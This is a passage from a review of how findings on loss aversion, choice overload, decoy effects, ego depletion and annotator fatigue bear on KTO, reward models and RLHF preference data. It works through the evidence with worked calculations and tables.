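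Unequal weights would not restore loss aversion in the original sense. The coefficient λ applies to outcomes below the reference point, whereas λD applies to every desirable answer, even one whose r is above that point. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the weights to act like λ only at the end of training, if all desirable answers are above the reference point and all undesirable ones are below it. Until then they work as ordinary class weights, which is how *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes them. *SLIME* (2026) presents them as a way to handle very unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples.

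Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, each bad answer would have a weight (λU) of 1 and each good answer a weight (λD) of 10 to 15. This favors gains slightly, if at all. They suggest weighting undesirable examples more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output, but a developer could choose that simply because a harmful answer does more damage than a dull one.

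Several later descriptions of KTO still emphasize loss aversion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs down should affect training more than a thumbs up, but lists both default weights as 1.0. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes an asymmetry between the two parts of the loss function to loss aversion. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) instead locates loss aversion in the way the curve levels off, though its derivation is for a variant of KTO that compares pairs of answers.

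The original method does have a small asymmetry of this kind, because the reference point can't be negative, but it works against loss aversion. Suppose β is 0.1, the reference point z0 is 5, and training has moved a good answer to r = 10 and a bad answer to r = −10. The strength of the training signal is proportional to σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), where t = β(r − z0). That gives 0.235 for the good answer and 0.149 for the bad one, so the signal weakens sooner for the bad answer.

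### Why KTO works

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With the Zephyr language model, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. Human judges preferred KTO's answers to reference answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the success of such methods partly to how the loss functions resemble human biases.

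If loss aversion were responsible, KTO should work best when bad answers count about twice as much as good ones. The researchers varied λD while holding λU at 1, which allows a rough check. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Weight on good answers (λD) | Bad answers relative to good (λU/λD) | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
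| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

Equal weights did best on both tests, and the ratio closest to the human average of 1.955 lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22 percentage points. On a coding test, ratios of 0.50 and 1.33 beat equal weights by about one or two points. These results come from one model and one dataset, so they don't establish that equal weights are always best. But they show that KTO can perform well without loss aversion, and that it can perform poorly when its weights resemble human loss aversion.

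The shape of the curve mattered more consistently. Replacing it with the logarithmic curve that DPO uses lowered accuracy by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. Using a straight line reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard to 6.1%. Removing the reference point lowered accuracy by about 4 points on each test.

An S-shaped curve resembles the diminishing sensitivity of prospect theory, but it also has a technical advantage because it can reduce learning from mislabeled answers. For example, an answer marked desirable, to which the model now assigns a very low probability, might have β(r − z0) at −5. The training signal is then proportional to 0.0066 under KTO and to 0.993 under the logarithmic curve, which is about 150 times as large. An answer this far out of line may have the wrong label, so KTO avoids learning from many errors by nearly ignoring such cases. However, it can also ignore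 correct examples that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation, which does not depend on how people feel about losses.

KTO's gain on GSM8K is also hard to attribute to human psychology. The training data, UltraFeedback, contained AI-generated feedback, and GSM8K problems have answers that a computer can check. Later methods also remove human judgment from the labels. *Step-KTO* (2025) marks a mathematical solution as desirable if its final answer matches the known one, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies KTO to feedback from running code.

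Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a family of "human-aware" loss functions and show that DPO belongs to it, although its inventors derived it from the Bradley–Terry model. In their tests, two methods in the family did at least as well as two outside it, with significant differences only in models of 13 billion parameters or more. But the definition requires only that value never falls as r rises relative to a reference point, so a loss function can qualify without loss aversion. And because the four methods differ in many other ways, the tests cannot show which feature made the difference.

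Later comparisons have not isolated the effect of prospect theory either. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that KTO's creators allowed unequal weights but used equal ones when evaluating it. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), a new method with no basis in prospect theory outperformed KTO on Anthropic's human preference data, though the new method's own developers made the comparison. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) compared KTO with DPO and three other methods on emotional-support conversations. All five worked, and some did better than DPO, so a method can evidently succeed with or without a link to prospect theory.

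In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom helped create KTO, added the probability weighting that KTO lacked. They built on the finding that training on a model's own fresh answers works better than training on a fixed dataset, with win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high on an instruction-following test. They argue that fresh answers better match people's sense of what the model is likely to produce. To imitate this with fixed data, they regularly updated the reference model and limited the influence of words whose probability had changed too much. With these changes, the gap disappeared when the fixed data were good enough.

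Liu and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people misjudge the probabilities of AI answers in the same way as the probabilities of winning money. Their changes also let a model learn mathematics while sampling new answers up to 64 times less often, though they concede that human utility seems irrelevant to that task. Updating the reference model and limiting large changes are familiar ways to stabilize training, so better optimization could also explain these results. A direct test would measure how people value better and worse text, then check whether a loss function fitted to those measurements beats one that is not.

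The choice patterns behind prospect theory have replicated, with effects weaker than in 1979 but mostly strong enough to support the same conclusions, though the reflection effect replicated only in reduced form. Whether most people are loss averse is contested, because the results of a large meta-analysis conflict with those of large representative surveys. The claim that λ is a constant near 2 has not held up, so it should not be used to describe annotators or users by default. KTO is a useful training method, but its success is not evidence that people are loss averse, and developers should choose its weights by testing them on the task.

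## Choice overload and decoy options

Two findings from consumer research suggest that when annotators rank several AI answers, their judgment of each one may depend on how many others they see and what those others are like. Choice overload is the claim that people who face too many options choose less often or are less satisfied with what they choose. The decoy effect is a shift in preference between two options when an inferior third option appears beside them.

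### The jam study and its repeats

Choice overload became famous through experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. At an upscale grocery store, they set up a tasting table with either 24 or six jams and gave everyone who approached a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller display. In another study, people picked a chocolate from a set of six or 30. Those with 30 options enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating, and they rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with six. When offered either money or a box of chocolates for participating, 12% of the people with 30 options took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those with six.

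Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, put the original choice overload effects at d = 0.77 for jam and 0.88 for chocolate, but they had failed to replicate either study. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found an effect of 0.02. Greifeneder's repeat with exotic chocolates and Scheibehenne's version with jelly beans gave slightly negative estimates, −0.20 and −0.27, though neither had more than 80 participants. The repeats differed from the originals in country and in small details of procedure. If such changes can remove the effect, it is not a reliable guide to how people choose in shops, and even less so to how they choose in annotation tasks.

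Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. The mean effect was 0.02 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive values indicate overload. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, effects were 0.27 higher in journal articles than in unpublished manuscripts, and newer experiments found less overload than older ones.

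### How an average of zero can hide real effects

The mean effect was near zero, but that doesn't settle the matter because the results varied by more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.02, about 30% of settings produce overload of at least 0.2, and about 26% produce a benefit from extra options of at least 0.2. That calculation probably overstates how common strong effects are. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the mean stayed at zero and most of the excess variation disappeared. Most experiments therefore found little effect, while a few found large effects in one direction or the other.

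Researchers designed some experiments to produce opposite results by varying a condition as well as the number of options. The table gives four examples from the data Scheibehenne and colleagues collected.

| Options | Condition that should prevent overload | d | Condition that should cause it | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | People had a clear ideal in mind | −0.36 | People had no clear ideal | 0.72 |
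| Pencils | One attribute described | −0.12 | Six attributes described | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | Four attributes described | −0.28 | Nine attributes described | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

The average for the MP3 players is 0.13, which describes neither group. An average over such experiments also depends on how many conditions of each kind researchers happened to run, an objection Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman raised when the meta-analysis appeared. But these experiments were small. The two comparisons in the last row had 21 participants each, so an effect as large as 1.21 may be mostly luck.

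Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, meta-analyzed 99 observations from 7,202 participants. They found more overload when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or people were trying to minimize effort. Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of offering more options was significant.

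The two meta-analyses agree on one condition, since Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that people with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options, by about 0.50 relative to everyone else. The meta-analyses disagree on whether overload is predictable. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no condition that reliably produced it. For example, sorting options into categories had prevented overload in one study, but most of the studies that found no overload had not sorted their options either. Chernev and colleagues drew their four conditions from existing experiments, some of which were designed to show overload. A stronger test would be to choose new settings using the four conditions, preregister a prediction for each, and see how many came true.

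Zhang and Xu (2021) offer a different explanation for the conflicting results in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*. They propose that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak varies by setting. Suppose the curve is symmetrical and an experiment compares six options with 24. If the peak is at 15, the experiment finds no difference, because both sets are nine options away from it. If the peak is at 10, the smaller set does better, and if it is at 20, the larger one does. Using mathematical analysis and simulations, Zhang and Xu argue that a curve that only rose or only fell could not have produced the published pattern of results.

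This would explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues saw no curve when they plotted the effects against the size of the larger set, since combining tasks with different peaks would blur it. But Zhang and Xu worked from existing experiments, so publication bias could affect their conclusion too. Even if they are right, a designer still has to find the peak for a particular task.

### Tests with charities and online shoppers

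Two recent experiments with much larger samples support opposite conclusions. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) preregistered the prediction that a long list of charities would reduce donations. Their 2,248 participants, recruited online in the UK, each decided twice how much of 100 tokens, worth £1.25, to give away. They saw either five or 40 charities each time.

The longer list increased donations slightly. When the list had 40 charities, people who could give to only one donated about three tokens more, a borderline significant increase, and people who could split their donation gave about eight tokens more. Letting people give to several charities had a larger effect, raising donations by about 16 tokens on average.

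Among participants limited to one charity, those who saw 40 charities in both rounds were more satisfied with their decision than those who saw five in both (by about 0.3 standard deviations), but they also reported more regret (0.2) and found the decision harder (0.5). This is hard to reconcile with Chernev and colleagues' conclusion that researchers can use satisfaction and regret interchangeably as measures of overload, since the satisfaction ratings suggest that more options helped and the regret ratings suggest that they hurt.

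The setting also made overload less likely. Yeganloo and colleagues recruited only people who had given at least £50 to charity in the past year, and each participant picked a type of cause before seeing a list. Participants therefore had a fair idea of what they wanted, which was associated with less overload in both meta-analyses.

UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes a field experiment that found choice overload on the Chinese retail platform Alibaba. When a shopper asked a seller about a product but did not buy it within five minutes, an automatic message recommended that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people saw a message. Clicks and purchases were highest with two products and fell with three or four. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the drop in purchases to people who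 did not start a new search. The drop was larger for expensive products, and smaller for clothing than for electronics or beauty products.

Chance is unlikely to explain the result in a sample this large, but the cause may not be overload. Every recipient could still browse the whole marketplace, so the experiment changed the length of the advertisement more than the number of options available. An algorithm chose the extra products, and the third and fourth may have been less appealing than the second. The researchers suggest that shoppers expected to regret a wrong choice, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from these other explanations.

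The number of options alone does not predict whether people will choose less often, since four products were too many in one experiment and 40 charities were not too many in the other. Only a test with annotators can show whether six AI answers are too many for them.

### What a decoy does to a ranking model

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, in 1982. A decoy is an option added to a choice between two others. It is clearly worse than one of them, called the target, but not clearly worse than the other, called the competitor. Suppose answer A is thorough but long, and answer B is brief but leaves out some detail. A decoy for A would be as long as A and slightly less thorough, but still more detailed than B. Few people choose the decoy, but adding it can make A look better.

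This matters for reward models because of how they handle sets of more than two answers. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. If the hidden scores are rA, rB and rC, the probability of ranking A first, B second and C third is

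P(A, B, C) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB) + exp(rC)) × exp(rB) / (exp(rB) + exp(rC)).

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the annotator picks A first with probability 0.665 and then prefers B to C with probability 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of about 49%. With only two answers, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the chance of picking A first divided by the chance of picking B first is exp(rA − rB), whatever other options are in the set. Adding an option can lower both chances, but only by the same proportion.

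Suppose annotators split 50:50 between A and B. A developer then adds a poorer copy of A, and 60% now choose A, 35% choose B and 5% choose the copy. The two-answer result requires

rA − rB = ln(50/50) = 0,

while the three-answer result requires

rA − rB = ln(60/35) ≈ 0.54.

No fixed pair of scores for A and B fits the choices from both sets. If 5% of annotators choose the copy and A and B have equal scores, Plackett–Luce predicts that 47.5% will choose each of them. Fitting the model to equal numbers of choices from the two sets gives a compromise, with A's score higher than B's by ln(110/85) ≈ 0.26. The model then predicts that A will beat B in 56% of direct comparisons, although annotators who see only those two answers have no preference on average.

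The example also violates a weaker rule called regularity, which holds that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one, because A's share rises from 50% to 60%. A decoy can violate independence without violating regularity. If the shares were 50% for A, 45% for B and 5% for the copy, A's share would not have risen, but the odds between A and B would still have changed.

Independence can also fail when people behave sensibly. If the third answer is an exact duplicate of A, annotators who prefer A will split their first choices between the two copies. Each copy might then get 25% and B 50%, so B appears twice as good as A. This shifts the scores in the opposite direction from a decoy. The problem is realistic for AI answers because one model's answers to the same prompt are often nearly identical.

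### Decoys in realistic choices

In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin questioned whether the decoy effect occurs outside artificial tasks, as did Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn in a separate series of experiments. Both groups found the effect mainly when they described options with numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. It was largely absent when people saw pictures, experienced the products or read descriptions in words.

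Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the decoy effect occurs only when people notice that the target beats the decoy and don't already strongly prefer the target or the competitor. The comparison is obvious in a table of numbers but may not be in two photographs of hotel rooms. Their reply is reasonable, but the effect they defend is much narrower than its reputation suggests.

Later work has not fully resolved the dispute. Lang's *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 such effects, from more than 40 years of articles in leading marketing journals. Most tests were still unrealistic, mainly because participants' choices cost them nothing, but Lang concluded that the decoy effect has one of the strongest records of the 15, with several demonstrations in real purchasing settings. These show that the effect can occur when people spend their own money, but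 not how often it does. In 2021 Trendl, Stewart and Mullett found no decoy effect when people chose between films, which most viewers don't compare attribute by attribute.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably raised the target's share relative to the competitor's but only weakly raised its share of all choices. An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of independence (changes in relative share) throughout, but violations of regularity (increases in the target's share of all choices) only when the decoy supported the higher-quality brand. A shop that wants to sell more of the target may therefore gain little from a decoy. For a reward model, the relative share matters, because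 any reliable change in the odds between A and B violates the model's assumption.

According to the 23-paper meta-analysis, nearly all of these studies used the same arrangement of attributes, so the results may not extend to other arrangements. There also appears to be no preregistered multi-lab replication.

### Pairs or longer rankings of AI answers

Alignment researchers have used both small and larger sets of options, mostly because of cost. In 2019, OpenAI researchers asked annotators to pick the best of four continuations of a text, so each annotator had to read the opening only once. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Meta used pairs for its Llama 2 models in 2023, mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts.

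A ranking of k answers contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An annotator who ranks nine answers supplies 36 comparisons after reading nine texts, whereas 36 separate pairs would require reading 72. But the 36 comparisons are not independent, because misreading one answer can affect all eight comparisons that include it. OpenAI's researchers found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings together, so they kept all the comparisons from each prompt in a single training step.

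Few alignment papers seem to use research on choice overload to set the number of answers annotators compare, and the consumer studies would offer little guidance. Shoppers in the jam study could leave without buying, and the main result was that more of them did so when shown more jams. An annotator is paid to rank every answer, so overload would have to appear as slower work, more ties, lower agreement or more mistakes. Consumer studies rarely measure whether a choice was correct, because there is usually no correct choice.

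Some features of annotation resemble the conditions that Chernev and colleagues associate with overload. The answers are long and differ in many ways, and annotators often work quickly and may have no strong view about someone else's question. Scheibehenne and colleagues also describe an experiment in which overload appeared when people knew they would have to justify their choice, as some annotators must. These similarities make it worthwhile to test for overload in annotation, but they aren't enough to predict the result. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but that figure doesn't show whether they would have agreed more if they had seen the answers two at a time.

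No published experiment appears to have tested choice overload or decoys with people ranking AI answers. A test of overload could present the same answers in randomly assigned sets of two, four or eight, then compare the time per comparison, the agreement between annotators and their accuracy on questions with known answers. To test decoys, one group could rank answers A and B alongside a worse version of A, while another ranks them alongside a worse version of B. If A beats B more often in the first group, the third answer has changed the preference.

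The size of such an effect is hard to predict. AI answers are text, and the decoy effect has been weak for options described in words. But two answers from the same model may match except for an obvious mistake in one, which makes it easy to see that the other is better. Researchers have already found the effect in AI judges. Valkanova and Yordanov showed in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored a job candidate more often when a similar but inferior candidate was also an option.

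Breaking a ranking into pairs does not remove any influence a decoy had, because the annotator judged A against B with the poorer copy in view. Choosing the other answers at random helps only if A and B are equally likely to appear with poorer copies of themselves. When all the answers come from one model, its most common type of answer will have the most near-copies. If decoys work on annotators, this would favor whatever the model already tends to write. Developers can check by collecting some comparisons as isolated pairs and seeing whether the labels match those from longer rankings.

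Choice overload, the claim that people are less likely to choose when they have more options, has not held up as a general rule. Researchers still disagree about whether particular conditions reliably produce it, so it is not a sound reason to prefer pairwise comparisons to rankings. The decoy effect replicates reliably when people can easily see that one option beats another, but much less so with realistic materials. That is reason enough to check whether independence of irrelevant alternatives holds whenever annotators rank more than two answers.

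## Ego depletion and annotator fatigue

Ego depletion is the claim that self-control, the ability to override an impulse or habit, draws on a limited store, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. If this is true, annotators who have made many careful judgments should become worse at resisting a fluent but wrong answer, and a user at the end of a hard day might be easier to manipulate. The theory is one of psychology's best-known replication failures, though a large study in 2025 supported part of it. Annotators can also tire for other reasons, so the evidence on fatigue needs to be assessed separately.

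### The two-task experiment

In 1998 Roy Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice seated hungry students in a room that smelled of fresh cookies. Some could eat sweets, while others had to eat radishes and leave the sweets alone. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without knowing the task was impossible. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for those who ate sweets and 21 minutes for a group that saw no food.

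Most later experiments use the same two-task design. Researchers randomly assign people to a first task that does or does not demand self-control, then give everyone the same second task. The depletion effect is the difference between the two groups' performance on the second task. The two tasks should have little in common except self-control, so that practice or boredom with one does not carry over to the other.

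In 2010 a meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues put the average ego depletion effect at d = 0.62. Evan Carter and colleagues corrected for publication bias in 2015 and estimated an effect close to zero. *An updated meta-analysis of the ego depletion effect* found an effect of 0.24 with one correction and no significant effect with another. Since the answer depended on the correction, preregistered experiments in many laboratories were a better way to settle the question.

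| Test | People | First task | Second task | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 23 labs | 2,141 | Spotting the letter "e" under easy or hard rules | Picking the odd number out of three | 0.04 |
| 2021, 36 labs | 3,531 | Crossing out "e"s, or writing a story without certain letters | Tracing impossible figures, or estimating quantities | 0.06 |
| 2025, 14 samples | 2,078 | 30 to 40 minutes of a demanding eye-movement task | Responding to some signals and holding back on others | 0.31 to 0.35 |

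### The 2016 test and the dispute over its task

Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis led the first of these tests, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). People watched words appear on a screen and pressed a key for each one containing an "e". In the hard version, they had to hold back if another vowel was close by. The confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.07 to 0.15. Neuroskeptic reports in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* that the study the procedure was based on had found d = 0.69, and that 22 of the 23 laboratories had predicted at least a small effect.

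Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another leading proponent, replied that the task had not depleted anyone. The 2016 version left out the usual first stage, in which people cross out every "e" for several minutes, forming a habit they must later override. Baumeister had suggested the task himself, but only after the organizers ruled out his preferred procedures because they wanted a computerized task that would work in any language.

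Dang (2016), in a commentary also titled *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, found some support for this objection. People who did the hard version reported barely more fatigue than those who did the easy one (d = 0.07). Within the hard-version group, people who reported more effort performed worse on the second task.

In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) answered that people still had to stop themselves from pressing the key whenever they saw an "e". Earlier studies had reported depletion after tasks of similar length, and some had also left out the habit-forming stage. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Drummond and Philipp (2017) criticized Dang for treating effort as a separate influence, when in the theory it is a step between the task and the depletion. They tested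 whether the hard task worsened performance by making people tired, and found a statistically significant but trivially small effect.

*Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis* points out that nobody had independently validated many of the tasks as measures of self-control. This makes the dispute hard to resolve, because proponents can blame any failure on a task that was too weak. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister argues that genuine failures to replicate are rare, but he counts a failure as genuine only if the first task succeeded in depleting people. He also argues that if the hundreds of positive results were luck, there should be as many results in the opposite direction. That assumes researchers and journals were equally willing to publish both.

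### The 2021 test

Vohs herself led the next test, with Schmeichel and colleagues. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) used tasks that specialists had nominated as typical of the field, and restored the habit-forming stage in 20 of the 36 laboratories. Participants there crossed out every "e" for seven minutes, then either continued or followed complicated rules for eight more minutes. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip, and half of them had to avoid words containing the letters A or N.

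People found the demanding tasks much harder (d = 1.64) and somewhat more tiring (0.24), yet their later performance was almost the same (0.06, confidence interval −0.02 to 0.14). This test is therefore hard to dismiss by arguing that the first task required no effort. A defender could still argue that the first task caused too little fatigue, and Englert and Bertrams (2021) concluded in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the question remained open.

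Vohs and colleagues also compared the hypothesis of no effect with one that expected an effect of around 0.30. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect. This ratio is evidence against an effect of 0.30, but it does not rule out a much smaller one. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.04, so a hypothesis that predicted exactly 0.06 would have fitted the data better than no effect by a factor of roughly

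exp(0.06² / (2 × 0.04²)) ≈ 3.

Choosing a hypothesis after seeing the result unfairly favors it, but the calculation shows that the test could not distinguish a tiny effect from no effect.

Other results leave the same uncertainty. The preregistered rules excluded 30% of participants, and when Vohs and colleagues included them, the effect size was 0.08 and statistically significant. Dang, Barker and colleagues found an effect size of 0.10 in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people, while *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* found no effect in data from the Many Labs 3 project. Even if 0.08 is right, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the control group only about 52% of the time, which gives developers no reason to reorganize annotation.

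### What the 2025 result restores

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) then made the first task much longer in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, in which people must look away from a cue that suddenly appears. Performance on the second task was a third of a standard deviation worse as a result, with almost no variation in the effect between the 14 samples. This preregistered study is strong evidence that long, demanding work can impair performance on a different task soon afterwards.

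The new result does not validate the earlier experiments, most of which relied on a few minutes of effort. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht accepts the new result, although his own laboratory had failed to find ego depletion. He notes that there are now more than 1,000 studies of depletion and argues that researchers must use longer tasks to retest their claims about decisions, prejudice and impulse buying. He adds that research on fatigue had long suggested that such effects emerge over hours rather than minutes.

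The result also doesn't establish that self-control draws on a limited resource. After half an hour of looking away from cues, people may be bored or may no longer care how well they do. According to Inzlicht, the main theories of fatigue hold that tired people become less willing to make an effort, not less able. Proponents of depletion have moved toward this view. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) proposed that the brain limits its use of energy before supplies run out, and Baumeister reports that a good incentive can restore a depleted person's performance.

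If paying people restores their performance, they had not run out of self-control. The revised theory can explain this as the release of a reserve, but a theory based only on motivation predicts the same improvement. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would have to measure the supposed store of self-control without inferring it from performance, and they do not yet have a way to do that.

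### Vigilance and the parole judges

Performance can also decline with time on task, an effect that is better supported than ego depletion and does not depend on it. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face and report the occasional jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed about 15% of these longer jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter or more after that. Researchers have since found this decline in vigilance in many other monitoring tasks, though they disagree about its cause. Part of it may come from observers becoming more reluctant to report a signal, rather than less able to see one.

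Vigilance is about performance on a single continuing task, whereas ego depletion is about what carries over to a different task. An annotator who searches thousands of harmless answers for a rare dangerous one does much the same task as Mackworth's observers. The parallel is weaker for someone who compares pairs of answers, because they have to make a decision every time.

A study of Israeli parole hearings is often cited as evidence that mental fatigue distorts judgment. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers, who won parole less often, tended to appear at the end of a session.

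Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations that scheduling could still produce much of the pattern. Favorable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would end each session with mostly unfavorable ones. The finding remains contested. Even if it holds, it would be weak support for ego depletion, because the judges both ate and rested during the breaks and nobody measured their self-control.

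### How label quality changes with time

Few studies have directly measured fatigue in preference annotation. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked quality over long sessions with three response formats. Its quality measure fell by 0.08 per hour when annotators chose the better answer, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used a new format that also let them record hesitation. Each format had only five annotators, so a few people who tired quickly could account for the differences. The decline fits ordinary fatigue, and the experiment did not test whether self-control had run low.

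Much larger datasets from other kinds of labeling show little decline in accuracy over long periods. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analyzed about nine million annotations of images by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy in describing images fell from 97.9% when they started to 96.6% when they stopped. Accuracy in checking other workers' answers rose slightly, from 88.1% to 89.0%. A worker's first five tasks predicted accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

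These figures cover each worker's tasks from first to last, often over weeks, so they could miss a drop that occurs late each day and disappears overnight. Workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, unlike an annotator on a fixed shift. The results are good evidence against steady deterioration over a long project, but they do not show how many hours a person can work at a stretch.

Annotation quality did decline in a smaller project, described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average length of a run of identical labels also grew,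 from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which the researchers interpret as labeling on autopilot.

The longer runs are weak evidence of inattention. If labels came in random order with the mix in the final dataset (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral), the average run would be

1 / (1 − 0.15² − 0.42² − 0.43²) ≈ 1.6.

A batch with more neutral tweets would produce longer runs even from a careful annotator.

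How close together in time the students labeled a tweet predicted their agreement better than working speed or tweet length. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines led the students to spread out their work in later batches. But the students typically took 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, so staying within a minute of one another on 901 tweets suggests that they often worked through the list together. If they also discussed the tweets, the early agreement was artificially high, and some of the apparent decline was not due to fatigue.

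### Where alignment work uses the idea

Alignment researchers often mention fatigue but seldom rely on ego depletion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue among the influences on human judgments and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits when labels drift over time. Neither remedy depends on the idea that self-control is a limited resource. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats poor labels as a problem of monitoring and incentives. Golden questions are questions with known answers that developers mix in with the rest to check an annotator's work. If tiredness mainly reduces motivation, rewarding accuracy on these questions might help as much as a break, though this needs testing.

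The most developed model of how an annotator's condition could affect training concerns stress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose that annotators make a fraction f of their judgments in this state, and that it raises the probability of choosing such an answer by δ. The overall probability then rises from p₀ to

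p = p₀ + fδ.

If p₀ is 0.50, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, the result is 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the validating answer gains a score advantage of ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12.

Training can magnify this advantage. RLHF usually penalizes the model for moving too far from the original model, and in an idealized version with penalty strength λ, a score advantage Δr multiplies the odds of producing the favored answer by exp(Δr/λ). With λ = 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 makes those odds about 3.3 times as high. These values of f, δ and λ are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that the shift occurs in RLHF. They note that preference datasets usually omit annotators' time on task and breaks, which outside researchers would need to test the idea.

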